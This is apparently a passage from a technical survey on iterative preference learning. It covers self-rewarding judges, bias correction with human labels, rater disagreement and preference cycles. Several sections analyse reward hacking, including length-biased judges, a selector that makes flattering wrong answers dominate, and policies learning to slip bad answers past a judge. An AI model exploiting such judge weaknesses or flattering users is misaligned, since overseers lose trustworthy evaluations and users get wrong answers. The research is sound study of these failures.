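
### A learned reward as the labeller

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested a cheaper way to continue after the human labels run out. They trained a reward model on existing comparisons, then used it to label the policy's new responses. A 13-billion-parameter gold model took the place of people.

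With 77,000 gold-labelled comparisons, ordinary DPO reached an average gold reward of 2.15. Training in several steps on responses labelled by the learned reward raised this to 2.59. Spreading the same number of gold labels over three rounds of new responses gave 2.67. On prompts from a different dataset, the three scores were 1.71, 2.41 and 2.46. The learned reward therefore provided most of the improvement without any further gold labels.

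Xiong and colleagues suspect that replacing human judges with a reward model works because judging is simpler than writing, so a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same comparisons. People agree with one another only about 70% of the time, so an imperfect reward can still be useful. But a learned reward becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. They therefore call the approach "a second choice" to new human feedback.

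In a larger test, the 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled three rounds of responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy. The final policy beat a version of GPT-4 in 30.5% of comparisons, but only 24.2% after correcting for length. The researchers suspected that the reward model favoured long answers. If so, its labels would have rewarded length in every round.

Developers can update an AI judge between rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends this but warns that a judge and policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same shortcuts.

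### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both writer and judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
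3. The same model grades each response out of 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times and takes the average.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The trained model is both writer and judge in the next round.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Relative response length |
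| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-training | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

GPT-4 picked the winners and can prefer longer responses, so some of the gain may come from length. The researchers also preferred the later models in a small blind test on 50 prompts, but people can favour longer responses too.

Most of the judge's improvement came before self-training began. The grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three points. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge, and they expected the gains to level off.

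### Where the gains stop

A simpler version of self-rewarding helps to explain the limit. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a response's reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives it. If we put this into the exact solution for a round, with the current policy as the reference, we get

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+s}$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. After three rounds at s = 1, it gives the first wrong answer 98% of the time and the right one 2%. If the right answer had started at 50%, it would have risen to 98%. This kind of training only makes the model's most common answer more common. A model that grades its answers can do better, but only if it gives high grades to good answers that it seldom writes.

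Grading can also get worse with training. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model learned by judging both its own answers and its own judgments. Its agreement with human judgments rose from 58% in the first round to 67% in the second, then fell to 63% by the fourth. With ordinary self-rewarding, agreement went from 63% to 64% and then to 61%. Both models' answers still scored higher on a conversation test after the fourth round than after the first, so test scores can rise even when grading gets worse.

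Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how judge and policy decline together. They trained models on safety questions and used GPT-5 to assess both the models' answers and their judgments of those answers. The answer quality of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 86.6% to 88.8%, 89.8% and 90.1% over three rounds, with little gain in the last. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. At the start, its judgments had matched GPT-5's 72% of the time, compared with 85% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that improved.

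The researchers then flipped some of the larger Llama model's correct verdicts, which reduced its initial agreement with GPT-5 to 72%. The first round of training on these labels lowered answer quality by only about half a point. By the third round, quality had fallen a further 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself, but only 0.1 points with a frozen judge. Most of the damage therefore came from feedback between judge and policy, in which training on bad labels made the judge worse and the worse judge produced more bad labels.

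This can happen because the same weights produce both answers and verdicts. Zhu and colleagues identified the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 test answers and removed half of that part. The small Llama model finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, which was still below its starting point. The researchers treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct, so their figures can't reveal any errors that GPT-5 shares with the models.

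*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes similar drift when one small set of added weights learns both to write code and to evaluate it. The share of training problems solved rose over five rounds, but performance on a separate coding benchmark got worse.

### Retraining on selected outputs

A model can also learn from a judge's choices by imitating the winners. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a model produces K outputs, a user keeps one, and the next model learns to imitate the kept outputs. They assume that the chance of keeping an output x is proportional to exp(r(x)), which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. When K is very large,

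$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the exact solution for a round of RLHF at s = 1, with the previous model as the reference. Imitating selected outputs for t rounds is therefore equivalent to one round of RLHF at s = t. For any K, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

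where r\* is the highest reward among outputs that the original model can produce. The average of exp(r) rises in every round until all outputs have the same reward. If the original model sometimes produces outputs with the top reward, the process converges to those outputs alone, in their original proportions.

The theorem concerns the selector's reward. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct at the start, 10% are flattering but wrong, and 30% are irrelevant. The selector mistakenly scores these 1, 2 and 0, respectively.

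| Round | Correct | Flattering | Irrelevant | Selector's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 43% | 54% | 3% | 1.51 |
| 5 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 1.96 |

The selector's score rises in every round, as the theorem predicts, while correct answers almost disappear. The theorem applies equally well if we swap the scores given to correct and flattering answers, but then 99.9% of answers are correct after five rounds.

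Mixing in real data limits how far the model can move. Suppose each round uses λ selected outputs for every real example, with λ below 1/(K − 1). Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if the loop starts from the real data's distribution, the model's KL divergence from that distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With K = 4 and one selected output for every four real examples, the limit is 1.39.

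The bound doesn't cover the example in the table, where K is very large, but we can calculate the result directly. If half the training data in every round has the original proportions, flattering answers settle at 39% instead of approaching 100%. With the correct selector and the same mixture, correct answers settle at 77%. Real data therefore limits both the damage from a bad selector and the benefit from a good one.

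The researchers also tested image generation, with a higher reward for images that a classifier could identify confidently. Over repeated rounds, some types of object became much more common than others, although object type was not part of the reward. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose.

### Models trained on one another's outputs

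Models also learn from other models' outputs, for example through text and images collected from the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on real data, unselected model outputs and outputs that people have selected. The researchers prove that both models settle at a single stable point if real data makes up a large enough share of each model's training data. The proof also assumes bounded data and strongly convex losses, which neural networks generally lack, but their experiments suggest that the findings hold more widely.

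More selection by people raises the reward of a single model, but when two models train on each other's outputs, it can lower the long-run reward of either one. Suppose users of a captioning model select vivid captions, and an image generator learns from those captions to produce exaggerated images. If the captioning model then trains on those images, it may become worse at describing ordinary photographs. Whether selection helps or harms depends on how strongly each model responds to the other's outputs, so analyzing only one model can lead to the wrong conclusion.

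### What a few human labels can detect

The most direct way to detect a judge's bias with human labels is to have people label some of the same pairs as the judge. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer of two answers 68% of the time and people do so 50% of the time. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of pairs overall, 100 shared pairs give an estimate of the 18-point difference with a standard error of about 4 points, enough to detect it clearly. A 3-point difference would need about 900 pairs to reach two standard errors.

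Simply adding human labels to the training data does much less. With 10,000 AI labels and 500 human ones, the longer answer still wins 67% of the time. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead estimate the judge's bias and subtract it from the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

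The sum covers the n pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. ℓ is the DPO loss for one pair, and the weights w adjust for any difference between the models that wrote the human-labelled and AI-labelled responses.

In the length example, the same kind of correction brings the win rate back to about 50%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, so the AI labels add a little precision. If the judge's verdicts on individual pairs were unrelated to people's, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 3.1 points, and developers would get a more precise estimate by using only the human labels.

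*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applied a similar correction to image generators, using human labels for 100 to 1,250 of 5,000 pairs. The corrected method did better than ordinary DPO at every number of human labels tested. The correction helped least when the model labelled its own training data, apparently because the model had already learned from the human labels used to measure its errors. Developers should keep some human labels out of training so they can measure those errors.

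Anyone correcting an AI judge also needs to know whether people share the judge's preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that correcting for length made rankings worse on a set of summaries, because people had also scored longer summaries higher. Human labels can show whether a correction brings the judge closer to people, but not whether people are right to prefer longer summaries.

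A small sample can also miss rare faults that optimisation later makes common, so developers need new human labels in every round. The method in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) needs them too, because it uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often a judge passes good and bad answers. If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, an overall pass rate of 76% means that 80% of answers are good. Once the policy learns to get bad answers past the judge, the 20% figure is too low, so the estimated share of good answers is too high.

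## When people disagree and the model learns one score

Checking an AI judge against people works best when people agree. People often disagree, but a reward model still has to give each response one score. That score depends partly on which responses people compared, so it can change between rounds even if people's preferences stay the same.

### Three answers and two groups

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each rater chooses according to their own ranking, and developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair.

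| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to A's score is zero, which happens when A's predicted win rates add up to its actual ones:

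$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = 0.6 + 0.6$$

The totals for B and C are 1.4 and 0.4. We can add ½ to both sides of each equation, as if every answer had also tied with itself. The left side for A is then f(r_A), where f(t) = σ(t − r_A) + σ(t − r_B) + σ(t − r_C). The left sides for B and C are f(r_B) and f(r_C). Since f rises with t, the answer with the highest total must have the highest score. Solving the equations gives scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

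Ranking by average win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with exactly these preferences, about favourite colours, and calls the result counterintuitive. Still, the rule tends to favour widely acceptable answers over polarising ones, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. The rule can also miss the best compromise, and *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case where it passes over the option with the highest total utility because that option never comes first.

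### The ranking changes in the second round

If the three answers start out equally common, training on these scores reduces C from a third of responses to 11% at s = 1, and to below 1% at s = 3. If the policy then stops producing C altogether, raters compare only A and B. A wins 60% of the time, so the new reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points, which reverses the earlier ranking even though no rater's preference has changed.

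If the policy draws both responses in a pair independently, B ranks first only while C makes up more than a fifth of responses, regardless of how the rest are split between A and B. One round at s = 1 is therefore enough to reverse the ranking. Pooling comparisons across rounds delays the reversal. If the first round had 1,000 comparisons of each pair, A overtakes B once later rounds have added another 1,000 comparisons between the two.

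A developer could easily mistake this reversal for a correction, because the first reward model picked the preferred answer in 40% of comparisons between A and B, and the second picks it in 60%. The second model is better at predicting which of the two most people choose, but that doesn't make A the better answer. Suppose the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. B then has the higher average value, 0.94 to 0.60. If the majority values B at only 0.1 and the minority values A at 0.8, with the other values unchanged, A has the higher average, 0.92 to 0.46. Raters would make the same choices in both cases.

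To tell what has changed, developers can show raters some of the same pairs in both rounds. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time in both, the new ranking comes from a different mix of comparisons, and it is not evidence that the first round's labels were wrong or that people now like A more.

### Near-copies and unanimous preferences

Rewording an answer can have the same effect as adding or removing one. Suppose a prompt has ten responses: five versions of answer A, four of B and one of C. C's share is 10%, so A ranks first. If the policy words C in three more ways, C's share rises to 4 in 13, or 31%, and B ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Developers must then choose how to measure closeness, and the weights can't bring back an answer that the policy no longer writes.

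The Borda result also assumes that the reward model can give every response any score. In practice, the same parameters determine all the scores, so improving the fit for one pair can worsen it for another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on their order. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can prevent this and also make the scores follow majority preferences.

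### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the rater's identity, mood and instructions. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines these contexts by Borda count, assuming unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs.

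They also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile among each rater's own utilities. A response that someone badly needs therefore counts for little more than one they slightly prefer. Their example is a college admissions chatbot that can mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information raises utility by 10 points for the 20% of users who need it and lowers it by half a point for everyone else, because it annoys them. Including it raises average utility by 1.6 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

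Preference learning ranks responses by average utility when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every response equally. But the researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, A would rank first with an average win rate of 60%, followed by C with 50% and B with 40%.

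Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, and its loss when a rater prefers response a to response b is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{v_a + v_b}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version learns a probability for each of several possible scores. A wide distribution suggests that people judge the response differently.

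To test this, the researchers used HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on the comparisons without labels showing which criterion the raters had used. They then gave each model pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Labels | Scores the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
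| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture. In the normal version, the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores when the labels were mixed, compared with 89% when the model learned from helpfulness labels alone and 77% from harmlessness labels alone. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile, which penalises those that people disagree about. Learning a distribution did not make the average scores safer. The experiment tested only how reward models rank existing replies, so it can't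 show how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

In the A, B, C example, the normal version can match all three win rates almost exactly by giving A a very wide distribution and B and C narrow ones close together. A has the highest mean but the lowest 1st percentile, so a cautious developer would choose B. That choice depends on the comparisons with C. If raters compare only A and B, the single win rate of 60% fits many combinations of mean and variance, and the reward model can't identify A as the divisive answer.

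### How far the average can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost when a model learns one score from people who disagree. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter κ sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. At κ = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

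Suppose a fifth of people value one answer at 1 and another at 0, while everyone else values the first at 0 and the second at 0.1. At κ = 5, each answer wins half of the comparisons, but the first has an average utility of 0.20 and the second only 0.08. If there are many answers like the second, comparisons give no clue which one is special. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

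$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.53 at κ = 5, where the best method can guarantee only about 39% of the achievable average.

Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this expression, or 6.4 at κ = 5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with κ. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never writes. The other responses' scores then mostly reflect how they fare against that one, which is a poor guide to how they compare with each other.

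Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be as severe when the compared responses come from the reference policy. This is usually the case in iterative RLHF if each round's reference is the policy that wrote the latest pairs. If developers pool old comparisons or return to the original reference, the distribution of compared responses again differs from the reference policy's.

### Voting rules

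Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower bound on distortion exactly, with or without a KL limit. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \Pr(\text{a response from } \pi \text{ beats one from } \pi')$$

This method needs a model that predicts which response in any pair raters will prefer, and training usually compares the policy's responses with those of its own earlier versions. If one response beats every other by a majority, the method chooses it. If the majorities form a cycle, it randomizes among several responses. In the A, B, C example, it chooses A in both rounds because A beats B whether or not raters also see C.

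The Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority vote, also chooses A both times. It needs several raters for each pair of responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers who replace raters' votes with the majority label before training are already using this rule, perhaps without realising it.

The main objection to both rules is that a majority can be narrow and care little about the outcome. Both choose A even when its average value is 0.60 and B's is 0.94. Voting theory also normally assumes a fixed list of candidates, but *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) emphasises that a reward model has to score responses that nobody has voted on.

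### Separate rewards for groups

If developers know which group a user belongs to, they can give the majority A and the minority B. Neither group's own ranking depends on whether the policy still writes C. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that separate reward models matched each rater group's preferences better but required more computation.

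People belong to many groups at once, and there would soon be too little data to train a separate model for every combination. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes group membership as input. They aim to ensure that no group would, on average, substantially prefer any fixed mix of responses to what its members receive. The method needs one comparison per person, plus everyone's group memberships during training and use. Halving the share of the smallest group roughly doubles the number of comparisons required.

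The test of the group-based method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. The learner saw only one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have scored 8% higher than the group-based policy, 12% higher than an untrained policy that served all four coffees equally, and 28% higher than Nash learning for the whole population. Nash learning for the whole population raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than no training. These losses are far below the theoretical worst case, which is unlimited here because simulated raters always chose the coffee they had rated higher.

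The policy learned after every comparison. Each pair contained one coffee from the current policy and one picked at random from the rest, with equal chances for each. This sampling keeps an unpopular option like C in the comparisons, but it requires a fixed list. Developers also have to name the groups in advance, and people in the same group can still disagree. For the coffee test, the researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data.

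### A reward for each person

Individual rewards avoid the need for groups but leave very little data for each reward. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that a separate model for every user overfits. A common compromise is to learn a list of features φ from everyone's comparisons and a set of weights λ for each person i:

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i \cdot \varphi(x,y)$$

Training a policy for every user would also take a lot of compute. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) suggests using best-of-n instead, which takes less: sample n responses from one shared policy and pick the one that scores highest under the user's own reward.

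Tests of personalised rewards have given mixed results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one response met a particular user's needs and the other was designed to ignore them. Without seeing the user's history, the best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 76% of the time. Four personalised methods scored between 49% and 68%, compared with 58–61% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size. The benchmark has only one question per user, which puts methods that learn from several comparisons at a disadvantage.

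Giving general reward models a user's raw history made them less accurate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that reward models fail to pick up a user's preferences from past comparisons simply added to the input. Their method instead updates a small set of weights for each user.

Ma and colleagues also trained policies against six reward models, but for only one round. No one seems to have published a test of training a language model on personalised rewards over several rounds of new human comparisons. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats its training loop, but the model itself judges the responses.

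In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) simulated ten users over 400,000 rounds of one comparison each. Most of the bad recommendations came early. Kang also proves that the total loss stays bounded if users' weights vary enough to reveal every feature that could change someone's best response, and keeps growing otherwise. The simulation had no language model, its rewards had exactly the assumed form, and every comparison included a randomly chosen response. It therefore can't show what happens when a policy stops writing the responses that distinguish one user from another.

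Even an accurate personal reward does nothing to prevent sycophancy, since it favours whatever the user likes to hear.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) keeps a single policy but trains it for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

Developers need enough data to learn r_g, the reward for each group g. One comparison per person isn't always enough, because an even split in the answers may hide two opposed groups. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal these groups.

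A harder problem is that the method compares scores between groups, but people's choices don't fix a common zero for those scores. Suppose the majority's scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 2 and 1. Without a KL penalty, the best policy produces A a third of the time and B two-thirds, which gives both groups an average of 1.33. Adding one point to all of the minority's scores would fit its choices equally well, but the best policy would then produce A two-thirds of the time. A minority of 1% would also have as much influence as one of 40%, because group size doesn't enter the calculation.

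Developers could set each group's average score to zero, but the average depends on which responses they include. When all three answers are included, the policy writes A a third of the time. Without C, it writes A half the time, even though neither group has changed its opinion of A or B.

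## Cycles, strength of preference and judgments that change

In the earlier example with two groups, majorities preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, so the answers had a consistent order. With three groups, there may be no consistent order. A single score per response also leaves out how much people care about a difference and whether they will still judge it the same way next month.

### Majorities that go in a circle

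Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

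Equal scores leave the policy unchanged, but it starts to move once one answer is more common than the others. Suppose each round rewards an answer by its average win rate against the latest policy, as IPO effectively does, and uses that policy as the reference. If the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, A's average win rate is ½ + (b − c)/6, because A tends to beat B and lose to C. The table starts from a policy that slightly favours A and uses s = 12.

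| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 11% | 77% | 12% |
| 8 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 12 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

Round 8's policy beats round 5's in 60% of comparisons and round 12's beats round 8's in 65%, but round 5's beats round 12's in 60%. Each round's policy also beats the one before it, so a developer who tests each new model only against its predecessor would see steady improvement and miss this cycle.

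The swings grow because each update lowers the average of log a, log b and log c. The update adds s times each answer's win rate to its log-probability and subtracts log Z, where Z is the policy's average of exp(s × win rate). The three win rates always average ½, so the addition raises the average log-probability by s/2. The policy's average win rate against itself is also ½, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z is at least s/2. It equals s/2 only when all three answers are equally common.

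*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) simulated a similar preference cycle with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. Iterative IPO cycled without converging. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave one answer almost every time, until the next comparisons favoured a different one.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning, described in the previous section, can handle preferences like these. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replacing the reward model with a preference model that predicts the winner of each pair. The method's solution is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

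In the three-group example, a policy with probabilities a, b and c beats "always A" with probability ½ + (c − b)/6, "always B" with ½ + (a − c)/6, and "always C" with ½ + (b − a)/6. The terms added to ½ sum to zero, so at least one is negative unless a, b and c are equal. The only policy that never loses on average therefore gives each answer a third of the time.

Small changes in group size change this solution only slightly. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33%, A has the highest average win rate, at 50.5%. A policy that simply maximises a Bradley-Terry reward would then always answer A, while the Nash policy moves only to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. Munos and colleagues use a similar population to argue that their method reflects diverse preferences better. Still, each person gets their favourite answer only about a third of the time, which is a poor result if developers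 could find out each person's group.

A preference model can represent a cycle because it scores pairs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one kind, which gives each response a list of numbers and combines two lists into a score that changes sign when the responses swap places. For example, we could place A, B and C evenly around a circle and score each pair as 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. A then leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 0.69, which gives the leader in each pair a 67% chance of winning.

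Munos and colleagues see a further advantage of preference models for repeated training. How often people prefer one response to another doesn't depend on how often the policy writes a third, so developers can keep the preference model between rounds and add new comparisons to it. With limited data, though, the model's predictions are least reliable for responses that people have seldom compared.

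### What the convergence guarantees assume

Training may not find a balanced policy even when one is known to exist. In many algorithms for such games, only the average of all past policies converges, while the latest policy keeps cycling. To use that average, a developer would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each response.

Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues, avoids this by training against a blend of the current policy and a fixed reference policy. They prove that after T updates, the KL divergence between the solution and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The proof assumes that the preference model is known exactly and that training can set the probability of each response separately. With τ = 1/12, which matches s = 12 in the table, the bound falls below 0.1 only after about 11,500 updates, which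 are optimisation steps against one preference model rather than rounds of new human comparisons.

The solution also depends on the reference. If the reference is the original policy in the table, Nash-MD converges to roughly 36% A, 29% B and 35% C. A policy that always answers C would beat it 51% of the time, so the penalty makes the solution only slightly easier to beat here, but the effect could be larger with a more lopsided reference.

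Liu and colleagues remove this dependence by repeatedly solving the penalised game and making each solution the next reference. They prove that the latest policy converges to one that no other policy beats. The proof requires an exact solution at every stage and assumes that some balanced policy uses every response the starting model can produce. That assumption fails if the starting model can write one response that loses to all the others, as any real language model can.

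They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 42 iterations, using a separate model to choose between responses. Iterative IPO improved quickly but then fell behind, and its answers became much longer. The best version trained with their method beat the best iterative IPO version in 56% of comparisons and the closest competitor's best version in 51%, a lead small enough to be chance. The model that supplied the training labels also judged these comparisons, so the results can't show what people would prefer.

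In practice, developers also have to learn the preferences. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for training on a fixed set of comparisons. It requires that the model can represent the true preferences, that a solver finds the balanced policy exactly, and that the comparisons cover the responses that this policy and its possible rivals would write. They doubt that the last condition holds in practice because policies often differ enormously. For example, two Gemma models of different sizes had an average KL divergence of 456. They therefore also study algorithms that request new comparisons during training. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that much of the theory ignores the cost of these requests.

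Practical versions differ more from the theory. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested one called Direct Nash Optimization. GPT-4o rated several responses from the current policy along with one of its own, and DPO then trained the policy on pairs with clearly different ratings. Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

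Tsai and colleagues say that the theory's guarantees don't apply to this procedure. Each result comes from one run, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge. The method also ranks responses by numerical ratings, which can't form a cycle. The gains therefore show that repeated training on rated responses can work, but not that it can handle cyclic preferences.

### How common cycles are

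How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings are related, which theory alone can't determine. If three people each ranked three answers at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives bounds for larger numbers of people and answers, also treating each person's ranking as an independent random draw. Real people often agree for good reasons, such as one answer being wrong, which makes cycles less likely.

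Individual people seem to have few cyclic preferences; the review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of a consistent order as relatively scarce. Even apparent cycles may be random error. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but makes each of those choices only 60% of the time and chooses A over C 70% of the time. Comparing each pair once would produce a cycle 22% of the time, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) accordingly argue in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study, that researchers need a model of how choices vary before they classify anyone's preferences as cyclic.

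For groups, the nearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In one selection of these votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model, so GPT-4 wasn't part of any cycle, although the votes violated stronger conditions for a consistent order. These results compare models across many prompts, and a cycle among models doesn't imply a cycle among answers to any one prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) warns that combining votes across prompts and people can produce cyclic patterns.

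AI models also make cyclic choices. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models produced fewer cycles, and that models with a strong bias towards the first or second option were more likely to produce them. Asking each question again with the options swapped, as developers already do with AI judges, should remove some of these cycles.

None of this shows how often human majorities form cycles over responses to the same prompt, which is the figure that matters for iterative RLHF. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests whether preference models can learn cyclic data, but it constructs the cycles by choosing a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, for each pair, so its results don't show how often a model will encounter cycles in practice.

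### How much people prefer an answer

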